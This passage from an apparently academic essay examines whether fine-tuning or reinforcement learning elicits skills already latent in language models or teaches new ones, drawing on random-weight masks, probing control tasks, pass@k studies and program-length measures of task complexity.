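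*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) also uses no pretraining. It shows that, with probability one, a one-layer transformer with random weights can approximate any function in a broad class of reasonably smooth functions when given a suitable prompt. The prompt has one vector for each sample of the target function, meaning a point and the function's value there. Hsu and Lai choose the vectors so that the network attends most to the samples nearest the input. Its output is then an average of the sampled values, weighted toward nearby samples. The network therefore interpolates between samples supplied by the prompt, which contains everything specific to the function.

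*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves the even more general result that a single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function if given the right prompt. Each function has a prompt that works for all inputs. The prompt is a program written in simple instructions such as "move left", "write 1" and "if this cell is 0, jump to instruction 12". The transformer carries out the instructions one at a time and records its progress in the text it generates. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and no limit on how much text the transformer may generate, and Qiu and colleagues set the weights by design, without training.

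The first step of the objection implies that every computable skill is latent in this transformer. By the same reasoning, every computable skill is latent in a new laptop, because it can run any program that someone installs on it. Few people would say that the laptop can already do what those programs do before they are installed.

It is doubtful how far such theorems apply to actual language models. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, point out that earlier universality proofs relied on weights built for the purpose. For one published construction, they calculate that memorising two short input-output pairs would take a prompt length above 10^(10^640). They also prove that, for every transformer, the number of pairs it can reliably memorise from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length, and that beyond a certain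 point a longer prompt stops helping. This is compatible with Hsu and Lai's result, because the limit depends on a cap on the size of the numbers in the prompt, while Hsu and Lai's construction needs larger numbers as the prompt gets longer.

### Counting the added information

The main reply to the objection is to ask how much information the intervention adds. Picking one of 2^k equally likely items takes k bits on average, whether the items are in a library, a random network or a list of prompts.

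Suppose a task has four yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 16 possible input combinations and therefore 2^16, or 65,536, possible functions. A random network with 20 weights has 2^20 masks, or about a million, which is enough for 16 masks per function. If each function does get exactly 16, the network contains the function you want, but it also contains the opposite function and all the others. Specifying the one you want takes 16 bits, as many as writing out the complete table of right answers, so the network doesn't reduce the information you have to supply.

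Now suppose that the masks are unevenly distributed, and that 1,024 of them, or about one in a thousand, compute the function you want. If you and I have the same shuffled list of masks, I can tell you the position of the first one that works in about ten bits, which is six fewer than the 16 needed to describe the function from scratch. This gives a meaning to Leibniz's veins. A network favours a function to the extent that pointing to it takes fewer bits than describing it from scratch. It cannot favour every function, because masks that compute one function are not available for the others.

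The same calculation applies to the image classifier. A mask over N weights is a list of N yes-or-no choices, so describing it takes at most N bits, or 69 million for the largest network that Ramanujan and colleagues used. Keeping exactly 30% of the weights leaves about 2^(0.88N) possible masks, which reduces the description to about 61 million bits, or 7.6 megabytes. The random weights add very little to this, since a few lines of code and a random seed can reproduce them. They contain no information about photographs, so everything the classifier gets from the training images must be in the mask.

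Sixty-one million bits is an upper limit, since many different masks may work equally well. It is far less than the roughly 700 million bits of a trained ResNet-34 stored in the usual way, at 32 bits per weight. But most of those 32 bits are probably unnecessary, so the difference does not measure how much the random network contributed. *Slot Machines* (2021) describes networks in which each connection could take one of eight fixed random values, a choice that takes three bits to record. On a standard set of small photographs, a six-layer network of this kind did better than the same network after normal training.

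Pensia and colleagues' own mathematics supports this reply. They count masks to prove that the logarithmic extra width is close to the minimum for shallow networks. A random network with m weights has only 2^m masks, and imitating every network in a large class requires enough masks to cover the class. Even for simple functions with d inputs and d outputs, m must grow at least as fast as d² × log(1/error). The number of bits needed to list the target's d² weights grows with precision at the same rate. In their experiment with handwritten digits, the mask had about nine bits for each weight it replaced. The mask therefore has to be long enough to describe the skill, even though the theorem seems to place the skill in the random network.

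Researchers use task data to find a good mask in a random network. Ramanujan and colleagues' search made 100 passes through the labelled images, just like normal training. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no efficient method is guaranteed to find the best mask for every task. "Training only removes what surrounds it" is literally true of the masked networks, but the training data determine which weights the search removes.

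Qiu and colleagues make a similar point about prompts. Their transformer cannot have memorised all the answers, because it is finite and there are infinitely many computable functions. The information that distinguishes one function from another must therefore come from the prompt. Bits are a safer measure of that information than tokens, because the number of tokens depends on how the transformer is constructed. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shows that changing one component of a constructed transformer can greatly reduce the number of tokens that its proof requires. If prompts may contain arbitrary real numbers, a single token can also carry any number of digits.

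Counting bits also addresses the worry about virology. A billion tokens of papers could supply most of the facts needed to pass a virology test, so a model's success after training on them is weak evidence that it had already learned those facts. Success after training on ten examples that contain none of the tested facts is much stronger evidence of earlier learning.

But counting bits does not fully separate elicitation from teaching. The telephone number from earlier takes only 33 bits to specify, yet the model did not have it. Perfect chess also takes few bits, because a short program can play it by following every line of play to the end of the game and choosing the best move. Qiu and colleagues' transformer could run that program from a fairly short prompt, but it would not make its first move within the lifetime of the universe. Training that gave a model a fast way to play well would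 supply a great deal of computation done in advance, which the bit count does not measure.

### The same dispute about probes

Researchers who study how language models work internally had this argument a few years earlier about probes. A probe is a small classifier that they train on a network's internal activity (its "representation" of a sentence) to predict some property, such as whether each word is a noun or a verb. If the probe succeeds, information about parts of speech may already have been encoded in the network, or the probe may have learned to identify them from its own training data, just as fine-tuning may teach a skill that it appears to elicit.

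*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), by Tiago Pimentel and colleagues, stated this worry as a theorem. Because a network computes its representation R from a sentence S, the data-processing inequality implies that R cannot contain more information about a property T than S does: I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If different sentences always lead to different representations, S can in principle be recovered from R, and the two quantities are equal. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) calls this result counter-intuitive, since it makes a representation exactly as informative as the original sentence, whatever the task. The triviality objection applies here too. If "the network represents T" means only that some probe could recover T, then it is true of everything that could be worked out from the sentence, even when the network is untrained, as long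 as it keeps all sentences distinct.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, had already proposed a practical check. A probe's accuracy depends on its own capacity to learn as well as on the representation it is given. To separate the two, Hewitt and Liang also train probes on a control task, which assigns each word a random label. The network cannot have learned these labels, because they did not exist when it was trained. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that does well on both could have learned the real task with little help from the representation, while a large gap suggests that the representation helped.

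The control task measures how much arbitrary information a probe can learn. Random labels for 10,000 words, with 45 possible labels, contain about 55,000 bits of information, which the probe can get only from its training data. The random labels serve the same purpose as the random table that Zhong and Andreas's frozen transformers failed to memorise.

The check has a weakness, because a probe's control score may partly reflect the representation it reads. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through a prompt, and it scored 74.48% on random word labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The high control score may arise because a word's random label depends only on which word it is, so a representation that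 makes words easy to identify would help with the control task too.

Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, presents them as the baseline for probes. The controls have become more specific. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, which is good evidence that they detected more than position.

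*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) explains that because representations preserve everything in the input, work on probing has concentrated on information that is easy to access. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* proposes measuring this by how much a learner with limited data can get out of a representation. On that measure, processing a sentence can increase the available information, which the ordinary measure of information does not allow. A trained network can therefore differ from a random one even if both preserve the whole sentence.

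### Which definitions the objection defeats

The three-step argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject or restrict the first step. If a skill counts as latent whenever any intervention at all can bring it out, then every learnable skill is latent.

Holding the weights fixed does not sufficiently limit which skills count as latent. If someone gives Qiu and colleagues' transformer a prompt that encodes a program for addition, it will add correctly and seems to pass Harding and Sharadin's test for trying. On their analysis, it could therefore add before anyone wrote the prompt, and by the same reasoning it could do everything else a computer can do. Harding and Sharadin might accept this for a machine designed to follow any program. It is harder to accept for an ordinary language model that can follow written instructions, since it would then have every skill for which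 someone could write instructions it can follow.

A definition can avoid this objection by limiting the intervention. If the mask or the program is longer than the limit allows, the random network does not have the skill. The objector can answer that every prompt adds some information, even "please answer in digits", so elicitation and teaching differ only in amount. That may be true, but it would not make the distinction useless, since many useful distinctions are matters of degree. The distinction would then depend entirely on the limit, however, and the limit needs a justification other than that it gives the results we wanted. The examples of the telephone number and perfect chess show that a limit on bits alone would not be enough. The objection leaves open whether some other limit would do better.

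## Definitions relative to a budget

A budget definition limits the resources an intervention can use. A skill is latent for a budget B if someone can bring it out of the model using no more than B. Otherwise, it is new relative to B. This limit blocks the argument that every learnable skill is latent. The definition also has to say how reliable the model must become, since getting a single success takes far fewer resources than making the skill dependable. Most of the evidence comes from sampling models many times before and after training.

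### Budgets in different units

People measure budgets in samples, training examples, computing power, changed weights or money, and these measures can rank the same two skills in opposite orders. For example, a model might solve a certain puzzle in one run out of 500 but never have seen a telephone number issued last week. The puzzle is far easier to bring out by sampling, because it takes about 500 samples, while the number would take about ten billion guesses. But the number is easier to bring out with training examples, because one may be enough, while a solved example of a different puzzle may not help the model solve this one at all.

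The number of weights changed is a poor measure of the compute and data used in training. Fine-tuning 10 to 100 weights, as in the experiments described earlier, takes a tiny budget of weights, but every training step still runs the whole network, and the training set can be as large as when all the weights are trained.

A method can also stay within a small sample budget while using a lot of computing power. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a way of drawing answers from a base model that favours those the model already finds likely. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a version that raises probabilities to the fourth power, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The procedure repeatedly redraws parts of the answer. The user gets one answer, so the sample budget is one, but producing it takes much more computing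 power than an ordinary answer. *Reasoning with Sampling* reports single answers about as good as those of a model trained by reinforcement learning, and *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reproduced the finding. Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the method raised the scores of three base models by 2 to 4 percentage points, leaving them 8 to 12 points behind their trained versions. On harder problems it gave no consistent gain.

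Money seems to offer a common unit for comparing sampling with fine-tuning, but whether a skill counts as latent then depends on how often someone wants to use it. Suppose that each answer costs one cent and one in 10,000 is good, so a good answer costs $100 on average. Suppose also that $2,000 of fine-tuning would make half of the answers good, which would lower the cost of each further good answer to two cents. Sampling is cheaper for someone who wants one good answer, and fine-tuning is cheaper for someone who wants more than about twenty. A budget of $500 would buy about five good answers through sampling but would not cover the fine-tuning, so the skill is latent if a few successes are enough and new if the model has to be reliable.

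Sampling also requires finding the one good answer among 10,000. A computer can do this with little computation for a program that comes with tests, but doing it for a chemical recipe might take a laboratory.

### Accessible support and reweighting

Accessible support combines several of these budgets. Li and Liu call a gain elicitation if training makes behaviours within a model's accessible support more reliable, and creation if it changes which behaviours the model can practically reach. That reach depends on the budget. For example, a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears at least once in 0.1% of trials of ten samples each, but in 63% of trials of 10,000 samples each. The behaviour is therefore a reasonable candidate for being latent under the larger budget, but hardly under the smaller one.

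Training can make such a rare behaviour common without adding anything to the list of behaviours that the model could produce. Li and Liu consider training that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model's probabilities. The ideal result is

q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β)

where p₀ is the base model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, q is the probability after training, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The symbol ∝ means that we rescale the results so that they add up to one.

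If good answers earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, the formula multiplies the odds of a good answer by exp(1/β). The odds start at 1 to 9,999 in the example, so the chance of a good answer reaches 50% when exp(1/β) is 9,999, or β is about 0.11. It would be 1.5% with β at 0.2 and more than 99.99% with β at 0.05. A modest change in β, a single training setting, can therefore make a skill seem to appear suddenly.

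The formula has no lower limit on the starting probability. Even a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10^400 reaches a probability of 50% if β is about 0.001. Actual training would never achieve this, because it learns from answers that the model produces, and nobody can draw 10^400 of them. The required β shrinks only with the logarithm of the probability, while the number of samples needed to see one success grows in proportion to the inverse of the probability. The formula leaves out this need for samples, which is what limits real training.

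Li and Liu divide training into four regimes according to where the target behaviour starts:

- In demonstration-covered elicitation, the base model already produces the behaviour often, and training stabilises it. Much training in format and style is like this.
- In tail reweighting, the behaviour is rare but appears under a larger sampling budget, and training makes it common.
- In barrier-crossing discovery, success requires a series of unlikely intermediate steps, so ordinary sampling does not reliably get there. Search, tools or rewards for partial progress may.
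- In the unsupported regime, the base model gives the behaviour no probability at all, and training needs new information or a different process.

The boundary between tails and barriers depends on the kind of budget. Suppose a solution needs four steps, and the model gets each one right 1% of the time. A complete solution then appears about once in 100 million samples, and someone who only samples is no better off than if the rarity came from a single step. But if training rewards each step separately, the model needs only about 100 tries to find each new step once it has learned the previous ones. A budget of a million samples is therefore far too small to find the skill, while a much smaller training budget is enough to teach it.

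No behaviour falls in the unsupported regime if we take "no probability" literally and sample from all of a model's tokens. Behaviours can fall in it when the sampling method discards unlikely tokens, as many methods do, but then changing the method would be enough to move a behaviour out.

### Whether reinforcement learning extends a base model

Researchers have argued since 2025 about which of these regimes describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer and rewards the correct ones. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it, researchers draw n answers to a problem, count the correct ones, and calculate the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include at least one correct one. If one of 100 answers is correct, the estimate for k = 10 is 10%.

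Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled models before and after such training, with k as high as 1,024. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the largest base model led by about nine points at k = 128. On the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American contest for school students, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

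Longer training widened the gap in one of their experiments, which used the 7-billion-weight model. The scores below are percentages, and the model did not train on the Omni-MATH problems.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH-500, k = 1 | MATH-500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
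| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The table supports their main claim, but on MATH-500, models trained with each of six reinforcement learning algorithms scored slightly higher than the base model at k = 256.

Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already in the base models. Part of their evidence is that a base model gave a high average probability to the tokens in its trained version's answers to two AIME problems. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because a long answer can be very improbable even when each of its tokens is probable. If every token in a 1,000-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 10^46. Repeated sampling more directly measures the combined probability of all the answers that would solve the problem, which is the relevant quantity.

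They also tested distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model beat its base model at every k they tried. So pass@k can detect an expansion when one occurs, and the stronger model's solutions are an obvious source of this one.

The best-known claim on the other side concerns ProRL, a recipe for unusually long reinforcement learning. Its developers reported that it expanded what a model could solve on tasks where the base model did poorly. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including four of ProRL's developers, tested this claim one question at a time in *The Invisible Leash?*, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 attempts. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Both models solved another 2,388.

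Some of this turnover must be due to chance. If a model has a 1 in n chance of solving a question on each attempt, and we test it twice with n attempts each time, the chance that the question counts as gained is 23%, as is the chance that it counts as lost. Chance would therefore produce about as many gains as losses, so it does not explain the difference between 175 and 48.

The results also varied widely by task. On a set of graph-colouring puzzles, the first ProRL model got 96% right in one attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On puzzles that involve counting legs, ProRL got 28% right in one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL got 30% and the base model 40%. On three other tasks, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest budget shown. Reinforcement learning does seem to have added some problems to those the model can solve, though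 fewer than it removed.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give a cleaner case for expansion in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They wrote new puzzles based on an old computer game about sorting robots and invented a programming notation for the solutions, so neither could have appeared in any model's pretraining data. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing because it never produced one. The researchers therefore first rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 more steps, then improved abruptly and eventually solved all the test puzzles.

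This skill was new relative to a budget of 128 samples, but it is unknown whether it was new relative to a budget of a million. The model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles, which suggests that its average success rate was below about 1 in 4,000. The rate could have been 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10^50. The result fits Li and Liu's description of barrier crossing well, since partial rewards led the model to a skill that sampling had not reached.

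In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how the results of training depend on how often a model succeeds beforehand. They trained models to produce a particular film quotation and rewarded only the complete quotation. A model that produced it 3.5% of the time before training reached 99.9%. A model that started at 0.5% reached 10%, one that started at 0.3% reached 0.7%, and one that never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples did not improve. They then trained a model on a single AIME problem that it initially solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only correct answers raised this to 10%, while also rewarding five intermediate steps raised it to 92%.

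Clay and colleagues conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviours with "vanishing support in the base model". Their AIME result does not show this, because a model with a 3.9% success rate has an 86% chance of solving the problem within 50 attempts. When they first trained the model to avoid the correct answer, its success rate fell to 0% and stayed there under both kinds of reward they tested. The AIME result is better evidence about training budgets, because the two kinds of reward produced very different success rates from the same model with the same initial probability of success.

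Theoretical work suggests why both sides can find examples. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that if rewards depend only on final answers, improving substantially on a base model can, in the worst case, take exponentially many rewarded attempts. But *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that small improvements in each step compound over a long solution. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time, it succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it succeeds in 36% of attempts. Every step was easy to elicit before the improvement, but the complete solution was outside any budget that Yue and colleagues used. Whether joining steps this way creates a skill depends partly on what changes inside the network.

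Small changes to a model's output can recover much of the gain from training. Zhang and colleagues compared a Qwen3 base model, which solved 10% of 120 AIME problems on one attempt, with a trained version that solved 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised its score to 13.2%, about a third of the gain. Using the trained model's choice of token wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. The answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model supplied around 250 tokens per answer and also determined where they were needed. The result therefore does not mean that the base model already had 90% of the skill.

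### Lucky guesses

When k is large, a model can succeed by guessing. Random guessing on a four-option question has a 99.7% chance of producing the right answer at least once in twenty attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and random guessing would produce the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. If a base model catches up at k = 1,024, the number of attempts may therefore explain the result more than mathematical ability does.

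Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, report that a base model solved every problem in a set of probability problems within 8,192 attempts, where the answers took only 30 different values. They propose reporting the share of problems that a model solves with at least a given success rate, τ, across a range of values of τ. Averaged over five kinds of mathematics problem, the base model solved 14.9% of problems at least a fifth of the time, and a version trained by reinforcement learning solved 22.7%. For success at least four-fifths of the time, the figures were 1.1% and 12.0%.

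They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of these shares, with weights k(1−τ)^(k−1). At k = 1 all success rates count equally. At k = 1,024 the mean success rate under these weights is about 0.1%, so pass@1,024 is almost no guide to reliability. If a capability is something a model can do reliably, a high pass@1,024 does not show that the model has one, though it may show that a system combining the model with a program that recognises correct answers does.

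Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses explained the base model's success. They removed AIME problems that the model sometimes got right without writing out any reasoning, and the base model still overtook the trained model on the remaining 18. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school-level problems, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 it rarely got right. On AIME, it did so for five of six, excluding one ambiguous case.

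Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different result in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They used a stricter measure, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, and compared a Qwen2.5 base model with 32 billion weights to a version trained by reinforcement learning. The trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every k up to 1,024, but it did not improve on Minerva and improved little on two easier sets.

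The disagreement may come partly from the graders. Wen and colleagues used a language model with 8 billion weights to check the reasoning in each solution several times, and confirmed some of its judgments by hand. Such a grader might penalise a base model for untidy or incomplete writing. It might also accept bad reasoning, and since one accepted attempt is enough, such errors accumulate as k grows, as lucky guesses do. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that, in a manually checked random sample, most correct answers had valid reasoning behind them, particularly at larger k.

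Flawed written reasoning does not prove that an answer was a guess. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found tasks on which cutting a model's reasoning short barely changed its answers, so the model must have reached them some other way. Rejecting answers with flawed reasoning removes many lucky guesses, but it may also remove real successes that the written reasoning does not explain.

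### Whether any budget has the right size

Yue and colleagues defend their values of k as practical, since anyone with ordinary resources can draw 128 or 1,024 answers. This is a sensible reason, but it makes whether a skill counts as latent depend on the price of sampling. If sampling becomes ten times cheaper, the same money buys ten times as many samples, and some skills become latent although no weight in the network has changed. That is the right result for a safety evaluator, because more people can now get at the skill, but it is a very odd account of what was "already" in the network.

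The success rate of random guessing sets a less arbitrary limit on the budget. If a random guess succeeds once in 30 attempts, the budget has to be well below 30 samples for a success to be much evidence of capability. This limit allows almost no repeated sampling on four-option questions, but it rules out hardly any on long computer programs. Because it is only a maximum, we can't use it to choose between 100 and 100,000 samples for a programming problem.

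A gap in the number of examples that skills require would also help in setting a budget. If every skill took either fewer than 20 examples or more than 50,000, any cut-off between those numbers would classify the skills the same way. The smooth curve for changed weights, described earlier, shows no sign of such a gap. Researchers can still choose a cut-off, as legislators choose a speed limit, without claiming that it marks a natural boundary.

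It seems better to report a curve showing a model's success rate at each budget. Much of the dispute over reinforcement learning then seems to be about which budget to compare models at. The trained model is ahead of the base model with one attempt and often behind with 1,000, so "training extended the model" and "training narrowed it" can both be true. A curve would also distinguish the graph-colouring puzzles, which the base model could eventually solve, from the robot puzzles, on which it had made no visible progress after 128 attempts. Someone with a particular budget can still use the curve to judge whether a capability counts as latent at that budget.

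Researchers have to specify which resource the curve measures, since a skill can require few examples but many samples. The curve also gives only an upper limit on the amount required, since someone may find a better prompt or reward, and a safety evaluator would usually prefer a lower limit.

Needing few examples also does not show that a skill was there before, since the telephone number needs fewer than model A's addition. The number of examples does not measure how much information they contain, because a single example can be a ten-digit number or a 500-page manual.

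## Measuring latency by the shortest adaptation

Computers store prompts, training examples and weight changes as bits, so we can compare how much information each adds to a model. We can then call a skill latent if a very small addition is enough to make the model show it. The most developed version of this idea came out of a dispute over what fine-tuning does to language models.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on only 1,000 examples of good replies, and crowd workers compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. *LIMA* (2023) reports that the model outperformed one with 65 billion weights trained on 52,000 examples, and that its answers were often at least as good as GPT-4's. The paper presents this as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that later training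 mainly teaches it which format to use with people.

Other researchers supported the hypothesis by changing very few weights, or by writing prompts that made base models follow instructions without further training. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", so it was unclear whether these results supported the same claim. Critics could also choose an interpretation that made the hypothesis false. Some took it to mean that a few examples should bring a model close to its best possible score, and showed that further training kept helping on many tasks. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objected that earlier studies had not assessed how much of alignment is superficial. It tested whether retraining only the network's last layer brought the knowledge out, and found that this did not work for reasoning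 tasks.

### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace the vague terms with the lengths of programs. For them, a task T is a set of possible inputs, a probability for each input, and a rule for scoring outputs. A program's score on the task is its average score over the inputs. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

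C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }

This extends Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs one particular string. The program has to contain everything it needs. A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems would presumably be very long, since it would have to understand ordinary language. It could be much shorter if it could use a language model. Conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ), is therefore the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ when it can read the model's weights, θ. The difference between the two is the information that the model contains about the task:

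I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

A model is "(b, δ)-adaptable" to a task if C(T_δ | θ) is at most b bits. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks require a long program without the model but only a short one with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide how short the program must be, so they report a curve of score against program length.

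The difference is close to zero for the telephone number, because reciting it takes about 33 bits plus a little code with or without an older model. This is the right result, since the older model contains no information about the number.

### Prompts, data and adapters as programs

To measure lengths in practice, Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote their programs in Python and added up the sizes of the script and of any file it needed. They built three kinds of program:

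- A prompt program contains a compressed prompt, such as a few solved problems, and places it before each new question.
- A data program contains compressed training examples. It decompresses them, fine-tunes the model on them, and then answers questions.
- An adapter program contains the values of an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights, and attaches it to the model.

The programs use the model to compress text. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, which is one bit for a probability of one half and about ten bits for 1 in 1,000. This avoids the problem with counting examples, because a 500-page manual adds little to a program if the model could have predicted most of it, while a new telephone number still takes its full 33 bits.

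The researchers tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and versions of Olmo3 with 7 and 32 billion. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. The script took up 3,704 of those bits if this was a prompt program, or 2,832 if it was a data program, leaving only about 650 or 1,500 bits for the compressed text. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-weight model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard quality scale.

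A network seems unlikely to learn to read word problems and do arithmetic from only 1,500 bits. Olmo3-7B with random weights also never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K after adaptation, while the pretrained version reached 67.6%. Together, these points are good evidence that pretraining supplied most of what the short programs used.

These results also weaken the critics' objections. Because the definition includes a target score, a skill can require a short program to reach one score and a long program to reach a higher one. A program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of one photograph, raised the largest model to 78.4%, and much longer programs did not improve substantially on that. Retraining only the last layer produced programs that were both longer and less accurate than the alternatives, so its failure on reasoning tasks does not show that no short adaptation exists.

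Further training by the models' developers greatly shortened the programs needed. After pretraining alone, Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score, while programs longer than 10,000 bits made little difference to the fully trained models. Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe the further training as making the skill easier to access. But they acknowledge that the developers' training data included material from GSM8K and from an instruction-following test, which may partly explain the change.

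This caveat matters because teaching also shortens the program. Once a model has memorised a telephone number, the program no longer has to contain the number's 33 bits. A fall in conditional complexity shows that the skill has become easier to get at, but either eliciting the skill or teaching it could have caused the fall.

### Adapters of a few numbers

Very small adapters limit how much training can teach because a few weights can hold only a little information. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half of the gap to full fine-tuning. At 16 bits each, the trained values would take only 160 to 1,600 bits, and a random seed can specify which weights to change. However many examples a model sees, a hundred 16-bit weights can end up in at most 2^1,600 different states.

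Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further. They changed each weight matrix W in the network to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions in W itself, and the matrices P are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v, which the whole network can share, so an adapter can be as small as one number. With 13 numbers, or 208 bits, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate written solutions raised it only to 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest a reason for the gap. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer, and all of it is relevant, while a written solution also contains many details of wording that the model tries to fit.

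They theorize that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. Another of their results fits this theory. In a comparison that takes its baselines from another group's work, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K with no training and only 91.8% after training 13 numbers, so most of the 15-point gain seems to depend on how researchers run the test. The average score across six sets of problems, most of them harder, rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers and to 55.2% with full fine-tuning. Some of that gain may also come from differences between the two groups' procedures.

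The required adapter size also varies between model families. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same score, and Llama models barely improved with fewer than five parameters. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, some of those 208 bits may have brought out memorized solutions rather than an ability to reason. They tested only mathematics, so it is unknown whether adapters this small would be enough for other skills.

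### Upper bounds and the choice of machine

No algorithm can calculate task complexity in general. It would have to rule out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will finish. Every measured length is therefore an upper bound, and some are probably very loose.

For example, after pretraining, SmolLM3 reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 5 × 10^10 bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that strong performance can require gigabytes, but 6.2 gigabytes is just the space needed to store all 3 billion weights at 16 bits each. The training data compress to about 3 × 10^7 bits, so a program that contained the data and repeated the training should score as well and be less than a thousandth as long.

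The result for random weights has a similar weakness. A program of about 10^11 bits could contain all the weights of the pretrained Olmo3-7B after fine-tuning, ignore the random weights it was given, and score 67.6%. The 1.1% figure is only what the researchers' methods achieved with their training data. They also tried combining a small dataset with a few trained numbers, but could not easily find shorter programs. They say this may mean that their bounds are close to the true values, or only that this method failed.

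Complexity without a model is even harder to estimate, because someone would have to find the shortest program that does school mathematics from scratch. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore do not measure the difference I(T_δ; θ). We know its value for the telephone number only because we know the company chose the number after training.

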